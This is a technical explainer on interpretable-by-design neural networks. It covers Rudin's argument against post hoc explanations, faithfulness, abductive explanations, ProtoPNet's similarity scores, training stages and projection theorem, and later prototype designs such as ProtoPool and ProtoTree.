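# Prototype-based and monotonic neural networks: two ways to build interpretability into a model

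## What it means for a network to be interpretable by design

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Banks use neural networks to estimate credit risk, hospitals use them to read scans, and phone makers use them to recognise what is in a photograph. In most of these networks, nobody can follow how the input produces the output, because the calculation involves millions of multiplications whose intermediate results have no evident meaning.

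Some researchers leave a network as it is and use a separate method to explain its outputs. Others restrict the network's structure so that part of its own computation can serve as the explanation. Prototype-based and monotonic networks both take the second approach. Prototype-based networks, most of which work on images, classify an input by comparing it with examples learned from the training data. In a monotonic network, the output can move in only one known direction when a chosen input rises, which suits tables of meaningful quantities such as income or age.

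### How a neural classifier works

A phone app that names garden birds from photographs contains a classifier, a function that takes an input (here a grid of pixel values) and returns one class from a fixed list (here a species). The classifier computes the class in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single unit that computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0). The predicted class is 1 whenever the result is above zero, so this network computes the logical "or".

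An image classifier has many more layers, which can be split into two stages. The first, the backbone, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors and is usually pretrained on a large general collection of photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a prototype network called ProtoPNet, in which a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each list is a latent patch, which means a feature vector associated with a location in the image.

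The layers after the backbone turn the grid into one raw score per species, called a logit. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If the logits are 4 for sparrow, 2 for wren and 1 for robin, the probabilities are roughly 84%, 11% and 4%, so the app identifies the bird as a sparrow.

Training needs photographs of known species and a loss, which is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct species. In the example it is 0.17 if the bird was a sparrow and 2.17 if it was a wren. Training adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the predictions, so ordinary training does not favour a computation that people can follow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language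 Models* (2026) attributes the trouble with explanations produced after training to the fact that standard training creates no explanatory variables tied to the prediction.

### Explanations made afterwards and explanations built in

A model is interpretable by design when its explanation can be read directly from the computation that produces its output. A post hoc explanation instead comes from a separate method applied after training. Two common kinds are the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output, and the surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one.

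The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a practical test for telling them apart. A model is interpretable by design only if its interpretable components are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. If the bird app computed its logits from similarity scores, editing a score would change the logits, whereas redrawing a saliency map would not change the prediction.

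The faithfulness of an explanation is easy to confuse with its plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually determined the output, and plausible to the degree that it seems convincing to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads one next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

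Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system to show how the confusion gets into experiments. Its heat maps highlight random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with the heat maps than without them, because they could tell from the highlights whether an answer was correct. Yet the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither user performance nor human opinion can measure faithfulness. That leaves indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important words and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

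### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for building the explanation into the model comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). If a post hoc explanation agreed completely with what the original model computes, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation worth having separately must therefore be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong for one decision in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

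Rudin also argues that a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still explain them wrongly. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data sets Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate the predictions well. It would then explain a prediction by the defendant's race, which the original model never used. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on it. According to Rudin, COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

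Post hoc explanations can also be accurate but tell the reader very little. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a "Siberian husky" and one for the evidence that it is a "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Both mark where the relevant pixels are but don't show how those pixels favour a dog over a flute.

Rudin argues that one often gives up nothing by refusing black boxes. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and the number of past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. She reasons that a finite data set usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large set of such models probably contains an interpretable one. She offers this as a conjecture about why interpretable models might exist, and it does not help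 find them.

The dilemma rules out perfect agreement over all inputs, but someone who asks about one decision only needs an explanation that is right about that decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accordingly takes a milder view than Rudin's, holding that post hoc methods can succeed in principle but come with no guarantee in standard practice. The dilemma also extends beyond Rudin's use of it to models that are interpretable by design, whenever a user sees only a summary of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that an interpretation is an approximation and so loses information, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

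Jacovi and Goldberg also respond directly to Rudin. They call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and argue that models said to have it should face the same tests as post hoc methods. Their example is attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the words in a language network's input. Researchers had treated these weights as inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they are faithful. Attention is a difficult case for the survey's test because the network does use the weights to compute its output.

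There is no agreed definition to settle such cases. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) complain in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that researchers either rely on metrics or appeal to intuition. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) complain in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that existing definitions do not tell anyone how to design an interpretable model. Rudin denies that an all-purpose definition is possible. She writes that an interpretable model usually has a constraint on its form that makes it useful to someone or makes it obey known facts about the domain. Monotonicity is among her examples, though she puts models "forced to increase as one of the variables increases" towards the lightly constrained end of a spectrum, far from full transparency. She recommends prototype networks for images, and as a co-author of ProtoPNet she is also defending her own work.

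### Explanations that construct the prediction

Requiring an explanation to lie on the path of computation is a loose test, because almost any intermediate number in a network passes it. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) proposes a stricter requirement called explanatory alignment, which says that explanations should be used to construct predictions rather than to rationalise them afterwards. An explanation must meet three conditions to be aligned.

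- The attributions, meaning the scores for how much each feature counts, are intrinsic to the model.
- They come immediately before the prediction, with only a simple operation such as a weighted sum in between.
- The features that they weight are ones that a person can interpret.

Lobet and Chiaromonte build networks to this pattern and call them PiNets, for Pointwise-interpretable Networks. Leaving out an optional scale factor, a PiNet computes its output as

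$$\hat{y} = a + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, z_i$$

where the $z_i$ are interpretable features, such as the pixels of the image, and the $\pi_i(x)$ are coefficients that a neural network works out afresh for each input $x$. For any single image the prediction is therefore a weighted sum that a reader can inspect. What stays opaque is how the network arrives at the coefficients.

An experiment with PiNets shows that an explanation can be aligned with a model's output and still make no sense to a reader. The experiment trained PiNets to detect whether generated images of grey shapes (squares, circles and triangles) contained any triangles. A version with a crude final stage for producing the coefficients classified the images with high accuracy. Each prediction was the sum of those coefficients, yet they picked out the triangles hardly better than chance. Versions whose final stage preserved the spatial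 layout of the image did much better.

A prototype network ends in a weighted sum of similarity scores, so the scores are intrinsic and come immediately before the prediction. It is less obvious that a person can interpret them. Lobet and Chiaromonte raise this doubt about networks that compute with learned concepts, because the names people give these concepts are subjective.

### Sufficient explanations

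An explanation can be accurate and still omit something the prediction depended on. Formal explainability is a branch of research that uses logic to derive explanations with guarantees. It defines a sufficient explanation as a set of facts about an input such that every input sharing those facts gets the same prediction.

An abductive explanation of a decision is a set of facts about the input that is sufficient for the decision, but would not be if any fact were dropped. Suppose a lender approves a loan when the applicant has a high income and either a clean payment record or a guarantor. An applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor gets the loan. High income alone is not a sufficient explanation, because the lender refuses applicants with a high income, a bad record and no guarantor. High income and a clean record together are sufficient, with or without a guarantor.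 Including the lack of a guarantor would be redundant, so "high income and clean record" is this applicant's only abductive explanation. An applicant who also had a guarantor would have two, because high income and a guarantor would also be sufficient.

In Marques-Silva's notation, κ is the classifier, v the input and c the prediction for v. A set S of features is sufficient if

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

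that is, if fixing the features in S at their actual values fixes the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

Marques-Silva shows that explanations from models considered interpretable can fail this definition. A decision tree reaches its answer by a series of yes-or-no tests, and the natural explanation of an answer is the list of tests along the way. In one tree trained on tic-tac-toe positions, the path for one position tests five squares, but two of them already guarantee the answer, so the full path is sufficient but not abductive. Such redundancy is a milder fault than omission, because it gives the reader more than necessary without misleading them about what would have happened otherwise. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to prototype networks, where the facts are about the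 similarity between latent patches and prototypes rather than about individual pixels.

### The two arguments

Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". The user sees a few pairs, each matching a region of the new photograph to a piece of a training image that it supposedly resembles, with a similarity score. The piece of training image stands for a prototype, a learned vector that the network compares with latent patches. These pairs explain why the app named a sparrow only if four things are true.

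1. **Only similarity scores reach the final layer.** Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, describe this step as common to prototype networks that otherwise measure similarity differently: a linear layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for each class and adds up the results. No other information about the photograph may enter.
2. **The region shown is the region compared.** If the display marks the bird's head, the score must come from the head.
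3. **What is similar for the network is similar for a person.** The score measures how close two lists of numbers are, and the reader takes it as a likeness between two pictures.
4. **The few comparisons shown account for the decision.** With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet computes 2,000 scores for every photograph.

A classifier from Marques-Silva that assigns grades to students illustrates the argument for monotonic networks. It takes a weighted average of the quiz, exam and homework marks, compares it with the project mark, and converts the larger of the two into a grade from F to A. Raising any mark never lowers the grade, so the classifier is monotone in all four inputs. A network trained on past grades could come close to this rule but still lower the grade for a few combinations of higher marks, unless its designers prevent it. If they do, they can tell a student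 who got a C that a higher exam mark never lowers the grade. That statement explains something about the C if four other things are true.

1. **The direction holds for every input, not only for tested ones.** Four marks from 0 to 10 allow 14,641 combinations, which a computer can check one by one. With more inputs, or with continuous ones, it cannot.
2. **It is the right direction.** The designers decided in advance that the grade should rise with the exam mark, and the network will obey that decision whether or not it is correct.
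3. **The inputs mean to the reader what they mean to the model.** "Homework" might be a mark for quality or a count of the sheets handed in.
4. **Knowing a direction tells the reader something about this decision.** The student wants to know why the grade was a C, and learns that a better exam would not have turned it into a D.

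## How a prototype layer classifies an image

Case-based reasoning is an old approach that classifies a new case by its nearness to known cases. It works badly on raw pixels, because two pictures of the same thing can differ at nearly every pixel. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, and measured nearness between those lists. ProtoPNet builds on their design but shows its prototypes differently.

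### Prototypes that needed a decoder

The network of Li and colleagues contains an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the encoder turned 784 pixel values into 40 numbers. The network also learned 15 prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers. To classify a digit, it computes the squared distance between the encoded digit and each prototype by summing the squared differences between corresponding numbers. For each class, it then multiplies the 15 distances by that class's weights and adds the results. Finally, it converts the class totals into probabilities.

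A prototype in this network stands for a whole image, but a list of 40 numbers means nothing to a reader. Li and colleagues therefore run each prototype through the decoder to get a picture. The classification loss gives the network no reason to choose prototypes that decode into anything recognisable, so they add three more terms to it. One is the decoder's error in rebuilding the training images. The other two are

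$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i)\rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the encoded version of training image $i$, $p_j$ is a prototype, and there are $m$ prototypes and $n$ images. $R_1$ is small when every prototype lies close to some training image. $R_2$ is small when every training image lies close to some prototype. In an experiment on computer-generated pictures of cars, leaving out $R_1$ produced decoded prototypes that did not look like real images. Leaving out only $R_2$ produced prototypes that resembled one another and did not cover the variety of the data.

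For one test image of a 6, the three smallest distances were to the three prototypes that decode into a 6, and the network gave that class a probability of 99.99%. The network weights distances, not similarities, so a strongly negative weight ties a prototype to a class, because being far from the prototype then lowers that class's logit. Some of the other prototypes were harder to interpret. One decoded into a 2, but its most negative weights were for 7 and 8. Li and colleagues point out that the picture looks like a 7 with its tail hidden and an 8 with its ends joined.

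Chen and colleagues dropped the earlier network's decoder when they moved on to photographs of birds and cars. They report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs, and that training is easier without it. Their network, ProtoPNet, instead shows each prototype as a piece of a real training image, and a training step makes the prototype identical to a latent patch from that image. Each prototype represents part of an image, so a bird's head and wing can match different prototypes.

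### From a photograph to the logits

ProtoPNet's backbone consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image network, pretrained on the photo collection ImageNet, followed by two small added layers. It turns a photograph into the 7 by 7 grid of latent patches described earlier. The last added layer maps every number in the grid to a value between 0 and 1.

Next comes the prototype layer. For the bird photographs, which come from a collection called CUB-200-2011, it holds 2,000 prototypes, ten per species. A prototype is a list of the same length as a latent patch, so the network can measure the squared distance $d^2$ between any prototype and any patch. With 49 patches, that makes 98,000 distances for each photograph. The layer converts each distance into a similarity score:

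$$s(d^2) = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a latent patch identical to the prototype scores 9.21, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Most of the fall happens close to the prototype, so a near-identical patch scores far higher than one that only roughly resembles it. Raising the squared distance from 0 to 0.05 lowers the score by 6.17, whereas raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the score by only 0.29.

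For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which belongs to the latent patch nearest to the prototype. This discards the location of the match, so a wing prototype gets the same score wherever in the grid the matching patch occurs.

In the last layer's weighted sum, the logit of class $k$ is

$$\text{logit}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score of prototype $j$. At the start of training, the weight is 1 if the prototype belongs to class $k$ and −0.5 if it belongs to any other class. Resembling a sparrow prototype thus counts for the sparrow and, half as strongly, against every other species.

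In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype for the head of that species and 1.447 on one for the head of the similar Brewer's sparrow. With ε at 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31, the second about sixteen times the first.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with two prototypes each. For a new photograph, the smallest squared distances are 0.05 and 1 to the prototypes of class A, and 0.3 and 2 to those of class B. As before, ε is 0.0001, and the weights have their starting values of 1 and −0.5.

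| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity score | Added to logit A | Added to logit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.05 | log(1.05 / 0.0501) = 3.04 | +3.04 | −1.52 |
| A2 | 1 | log(2 / 1.0001) = 0.69 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
| B1 | 0.3 | log(1.3 / 0.3001) = 1.47 | −0.73 | +1.47 |
| B2 | 2 | log(3 / 2.0001) = 0.41 | −0.20 | +0.41 |
| Total, before rounding | | | 2.80 | 0.00 |

The scores for class A add up to 3.74 and those for class B to 1.87. Class A's logit is therefore 3.74 − 0.5 × 1.87 = 2.80, and class B's is 1.87 − 0.5 × 3.74 = 0.00. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 94% and 6%.

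A reader can also use the table to work out what would have changed the answer. If the nearest patch had been at a squared distance of 1 from prototype A1, as it was from A2, the A1 score would have dropped from 3.04 to 0.69. The logits would then have been 0.45 and 1.18, and the network would have chosen class B.

### The three stages of training

Training starts with gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights that trains ordinary networks. In this stage it adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the last layer keeps its weights of 1 and −0.5. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus two further terms, $\lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$, where the two λs set how much each term counts. The cluster cost is

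$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in \text{patches}(f(x_i))} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2$$

and the separation cost is

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in \text{patches}(f(x_i))} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2$$

where $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes that belong to the correct class of image $i$, and $z$ runs over the image's latent patches. The cluster cost falls when some patch of each training image moves closer to some prototype of its own class. The separation cost has a minus sign, so it falls when the closest prototype of any other class moves further away.

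If the photograph in the worked example were a training image of class A, it would contribute 0.05 to the cluster cost and −0.3 to the separation cost. *HyperPG* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues), which compares ways to define prototypes, gives ProtoPNet's λs as 0.8 for the cluster cost and 0.08 for the separation cost. With these values, the photograph's share of the loss would be about 0.075: 0.059 from the cross-entropy, 0.040 from the cluster cost and −0.024 from the separation cost.

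Keeping the last layer fixed also helps separate the classes. If a latent patch from a sparrow photograph comes too close to a wren prototype, the weight of −0.5 lowers the sparrow's logit and the cross-entropy rises. This weight and the separation cost both discourage prototypes of features that many species share, because they would score highly on photographs of other species.

The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its class:

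$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \lVert z - p_j\rVert$$

where $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains every latent patch of every training image of that class. Each prototype now has an exact source. If one runs the source image through the network again, the prototype gets the maximum score of 9.21, provided that the backbone has not changed in the meantime. Projection also makes up for a gap in the costs. The cluster cost resembles $R_2$ in the older network, because it brings images close to prototypes, but ProtoPNet has no counterpart to $R_1$, which brought every prototype close to an image. A prototype that is never the closest one to any training image of its class gets no pull from the cluster cost at all. Projection moves it onto a real patch regardless, however far away that patch is.

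In the third stage, training freezes the backbone and the prototypes and adjusts only the weights of the last layer, by solving

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{CrsEnt}_i + \lambda \sum_{k}\ \sum_{j:\,p_j \notin P_k} |w_{kj}|$$

where $\text{CrsEnt}_i$ is the cross-entropy for image $i$. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes towards zero the weights between each class and the prototypes of other classes. The problem is convex, meaning that any solution that no small change can improve is also the best solution overall. Chen and colleagues want the negative weights to shrink because they would rather the network identified a bird by what it resembles than by ruling out other species. If the negative weights in the worked example shrank to zero and the others stayed at 1, the logits would be 3.74 and 1.87 and the probability of class A would drop to 87%.

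The penalty doesn't force those weights all the way to zero or stop them from being negative. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of networks whose prototypes represent parts of an input, describes ProtoPNet's last layer as constrained to positive weights, but the training procedure that Chen and colleagues set out doesn't impose that constraint. An explanation of a trained ProtoPNet's output that lists only the resemblances to the winning class may therefore leave out some negative contributions.

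Training can repeat the three stages. *HyperPG* describes the full procedure as complex and sensitive to its settings, with warm-up phases, separate optimisers for different stages and a schedule of learning rates (the sizes of the adjustments). For example, a ProtoPNet variant in *This Looks Like Those* (2023) trains the prototypes and the added layers for five passes through the training data, trains them together with the backbone for ten more, and then trains the last layer for another twenty after discarding some prototypes.

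The training recipe affects accuracy considerably. In the *HyperPG* experiments, replacing it with a single optimiser and no schedule lowered the accuracy of ProtoPNet's distance-based prototypes on the bird photographs from 73.9% to 61.4% with one common backbone. Accuracy fell less, from 78.5% to 71.7%, for prototypes that used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, trained ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant breast masses in X-ray images with 30 combinations of settings, including learning rates, loss weights and the number of prototypes. Average accuracy in cross-validation was 57% for one combination and 76% for another.

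Later networks often keep the cluster and separation costs but change the measure of similarity. In the experiments in *This Looks Better than That* (2024), cosine similarity tended to give higher accuracy than distance across all six backbones tested. The reference models in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) also use cosine similarity, with cluster and separation costs adapted to it and a sparsity penalty on the last layer.

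### What projection can change

Projection alters the prototypes after the network has learned to classify with them, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds how much worse the prediction can get for an image that the network classified correctly before projection. In the theorem, $b$ is a prototype before projection, $a$ is the same prototype afterwards, and $z$ is the image's nearest latent patch to $b$. The theorem has four assumptions.

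- For every prototype, $z$ is still the nearest patch after projection.
- The prototypes move only a little. There must be a number δ between 0 and 1 such that every prototype of the correct class satisfies $\lVert a-b\rVert \le (\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\lVert z-b\rVert$ and $\lVert z-b\rVert \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$. Every prototype of the other classes must satisfy $\lVert a-b\rVert \le \theta\lVert z-b\rVert - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where θ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
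- Each class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$.
- In the last layer, the weight between a class and its own prototypes is 1, and the weight between a class and all other prototypes is 0.

Under these assumptions, projection lowers the correct class's logit by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and raises any other logit by at most the same amount. If the two highest logits were at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart before projection, the prediction stays the same.

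With δ at 0.5, for example, a prototype of the correct class may move by up to 22% of its distance from $z$, and that distance may not exceed 0.71. A prototype of another class may move by up to 18% of its distance from $z$, minus 0.01 if ε is 0.0001.

In Chen and colleagues' summary of the theorem, small movements do not change predictions made correctly "with some confidence", but the confidence required is very high. For any δ between 0 and 1, $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the logits must be more than 20 log 2, or 13.9, apart. Softmax turns that gap into odds of over a million to one in favour of the correct class. The required gap stays above 13.9 even when the prototypes hardly move, although prototypes that did not move at all could not change any logit. The bound is therefore very loose, and projection may well leave intact many predictions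 that the theorem does not cover.

The other assumptions are also demanding. Every prototype of the correct class must have a latent patch less than 1 away, but the cluster cost penalizes only the distance to the closest one. The photograph in the worked example doesn't meet this condition, because its nearest patch to A2 is exactly 1 away. The assumption about the last layer doesn't hold at the first projection, when the weights for other classes' prototypes are still −0.5. The training stage that shrinks them comes afterwards.

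Even where the theorem applies, it covers only whether projection changes a prediction, not whether the chosen patch shows a feature that a birdwatcher would consider relevant. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) found that projection tended to pull prototypes closer to confounds, which are features that happen to accompany a class in the training data without being part of it. For example, a seabird prototype could become a patch of sea. Elhadri and colleagues find less theoretical analysis in recent work than in early papers such as Chen and colleagues'.

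### Drawing a prototype

Projection gives each prototype a source image. To mark the part of that image the prototype represents, Chen and colleagues run the image through the trained network, take the prototype's activation map (the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores from which the network picks the highest), and enlarge it to the size of the image. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) specify in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the enlargement uses bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the original 49.

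The display draws the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel whose value is at or above the 95th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 2,500 pixels qualify. The box is roughly 50 pixels wide if they form one compact square, and larger if they are spread out.

The same procedure marks the matching region in a new photograph. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the display boxes a red-bellied woodpecker's head beside a prototype of a woodpecker's head, with a score of 6.499, and its wing beside a wing prototype, with a score of 4.392. The scores come from the computation that produces the logits. A separate step draws the boxes, and Carmichael and colleagues dispute that the boxes mark what the network compared.

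### Why the scores are the only route to the output

ProtoPNet is built so that only similarity scores reach its final layer, which satisfies the first premise of the argument for prototype networks. Two photographs with the same scores therefore get the same logits, however different they look. The layer also adds no constant to the logits.

Chen and colleagues raise accuracy by adding together the logits of several ProtoPNets with different backbones. The result is still a weighted sum of similarity scores, though three networks produce 6,000 scores for each photograph. Other designs complicate the path from comparison to output. Carmichael and colleagues mention ViT-NeT, which learns prototypes but puts additional layers after the comparison.

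The scores themselves are much harder to explain. The backbone is an ordinary deep network, and a single latent patch can be a complicated function of every pixel in the image. Gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, so it can give any two pieces of image similar latent representations if that lowers the loss. A high score means that a latent patch is close to a prototype, but, as Elhadri and colleagues note, it doesn't show whether shape, colour or texture made them close.

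The premise guarantees little by itself, as an extreme case shows. Imagine a backbone that identifies the species by some unknown means and then writes that species' prototype into one position of the grid. The cluster cost would be zero, and the separation cost would be low as long as the prototypes of different species were far apart. Projection would change nothing, because the grids of the training images would already contain exact copies of the prototypes. The similarity scores would still be the only route to the output, and the arithmetic in the explanation would be correct. But the backbone would have identified the species before any comparison with the prototypes, so the comparison would not explain how it did so.

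No evidence suggests that ProtoPNet works like this, but neither its loss nor its last layer rules it out. Li and colleagues claimed only that their own network allows users to "partially trace the path of classification".

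## What can serve as a prototype

In ProtoPNet, a prototype is one vector that belongs to one class and equals one latent patch from a training image. Later designs changed each part of that definition, usually to fix a specific problem.

Most of them address redundancy. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per species whether or not the species has ten distinctive parts, and its loss has no term that keeps those prototypes apart. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) gives an example in which six of one species' ten prototypes show nearly identical wing patterns. Prototypes also repeat across species because, as Elhadri and colleagues point out, some parts distinguish a group of classes rather than a single one. If five species have a red throat, ProtoPNet needs five prototypes to use it as evidence for each of them.

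### Parts that several classes share

*ProtoPShare* (2020) removes repeated prototypes after training. According to Zielinski (2023), one of its designers, it trains a ProtoPNet in the usual way, then repeatedly merges the two most similar prototypes. Two prototypes count as similar if they activate alike on the training images, even if their vectors lie far apart. *ProtoPShare* shows pairs that only this measure finds, and presents finding them as the measure's main advantage over ordinary distance. A possible weakness is that prototypes for two different parts that always appear together, such as a species' crest and its wing bar, might also activate alike.

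ProtoPool, the network in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), shares one pool of prototypes among all classes from the start. Each class has a fixed number of slots to fill from the pool. Each slot holds a probability for every prototype, and training adjusts these probabilities along with the rest of the network.

Each slot should end up with one prototype. To achieve this, ProtoPool uses the Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the slot's scores and applies a softmax with adjustable sharpness. The sharper the softmax, the closer the result is to a single choice. Picking the most probable prototype directly would give gradient descent no useful gradient, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice unchanged. A further loss term pushes the slots of one class towards different prototypes.

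ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. In ProtoPNet, a prototype can score highly across much of an image. ProtoPool's "focal similarity" is high only if the prototype resembles a narrow area much more than it resembles the image on average.

Sharing prototypes across classes may make explanations harder to follow. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study in which this sharing made ProtoPool significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet.

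Lin and Wright address repeats within a class instead. Their network uses attention, which recomputes the vector at each grid position as a weighted mix of the vectors from all positions. It has ten attention heads, each with its own weights, so it produces ten versions of the grid. Each species has one prototype per head, and the network compares each prototype only with its own head's grid.

Lin and Wright write that this pairing guarantees the heads' specialisation carries over to the prototypes. The pairing is guaranteed, but two heads could still learn to represent the same wing, so Lin and Wright add a loss term to discourage this. Some versions add another term that penalises prototypes for activating on the background.

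To measure the result, they define a Diversity score, which is higher when prototypes overlap less and spread more evenly over the bird's parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.152 and the new network 0.277, or 0.427 with the background penalty. The penalty, which requires a mask of the bird, accounts for more than half of the total gain. Each species keeps its own ten prototypes, so repeats between species remain.

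### Parts as tests in a tree

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces ProtoPNet's weighted sum with a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype and tests whether that prototype is present anywhere in the photograph. Each leaf, or end point, holds probabilities for the classes. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager from a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

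During training, each test sends the photograph down both branches with different weights. If $d$ is the distance from the test's prototype to the nearest latent patch, the right branch ("present") gets weight $e^{-d}$ and the left branch gets $1 - e^{-d}$. The weight of a leaf is the product of the weights along its path, and the prediction is the weighted average of all the leaves' probabilities.

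Suppose a photograph has a patch at distance 0.1 from a red-chest prototype, and its nearest patch to an eye-stripe prototype is at distance 2. The first test sends the photograph right with weight 0.90, and the second sends it left with weight 0.86. The leaf for "red chest, no eye stripe" gets the product of these weights, about 0.78.

After training, a user can replace the graded answers with yes or no by going right whenever $e^{-d}$ exceeds 0.5, or equivalently when $d$ is below 0.69. The user can also follow only the path to the leaf with the greatest weight. On the bird photographs, this second method gave the same prediction as the full tree for 99.9% of test images.

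ProtoTree's prototypes don't belong to a class, so projection can replace them with patches from any training image. A tree with nine levels starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues then removed branches whose leaves favoured no class, which left about 202 prototypes for 200 species. Before projection, the remaining prototypes were on average 0.002 from a real latent patch, so projecting once after training hardly changed the predictions.

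In a tree, a single patch near the root has to divide the whole data set in two, and Nauta and colleagues found such prototypes less clear than those near the leaves. Some of the tree's tests also relied on the background. One used a green leaf to distinguish a gray catbird from a black tern, because the photographs of terns usually showed sky or water.

### Movable parts and sets of patches

A ProtoPNet prototype matches one grid position at a time, which suits a rigid part such as a beak better than a wing, whose shape changes when the bird spreads it. Deformable ProtoPNet therefore builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another to fit the photograph. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as spatial deformation to capture flexible object parts. ProtoViT brings movable prototypes to vision transformers, which divide an image into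 patches and relate them through attention.

A prototype shown as a single picture is often ambiguous. A patch showing a brown, streaked breast could stand for the colour, the streaks or the position on the body. ProtoConcepts, introduced in *This Looks Like Those*, represents a prototype by several training patches, so a reader can look for what they have in common. Elhadri and colleagues show that several examples make the visual pattern of a bird called the brown thrasher clearer than a single one does. They add that the reader still has to infer the concept, because the prototype has no label.

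### Feature channels as prototypes

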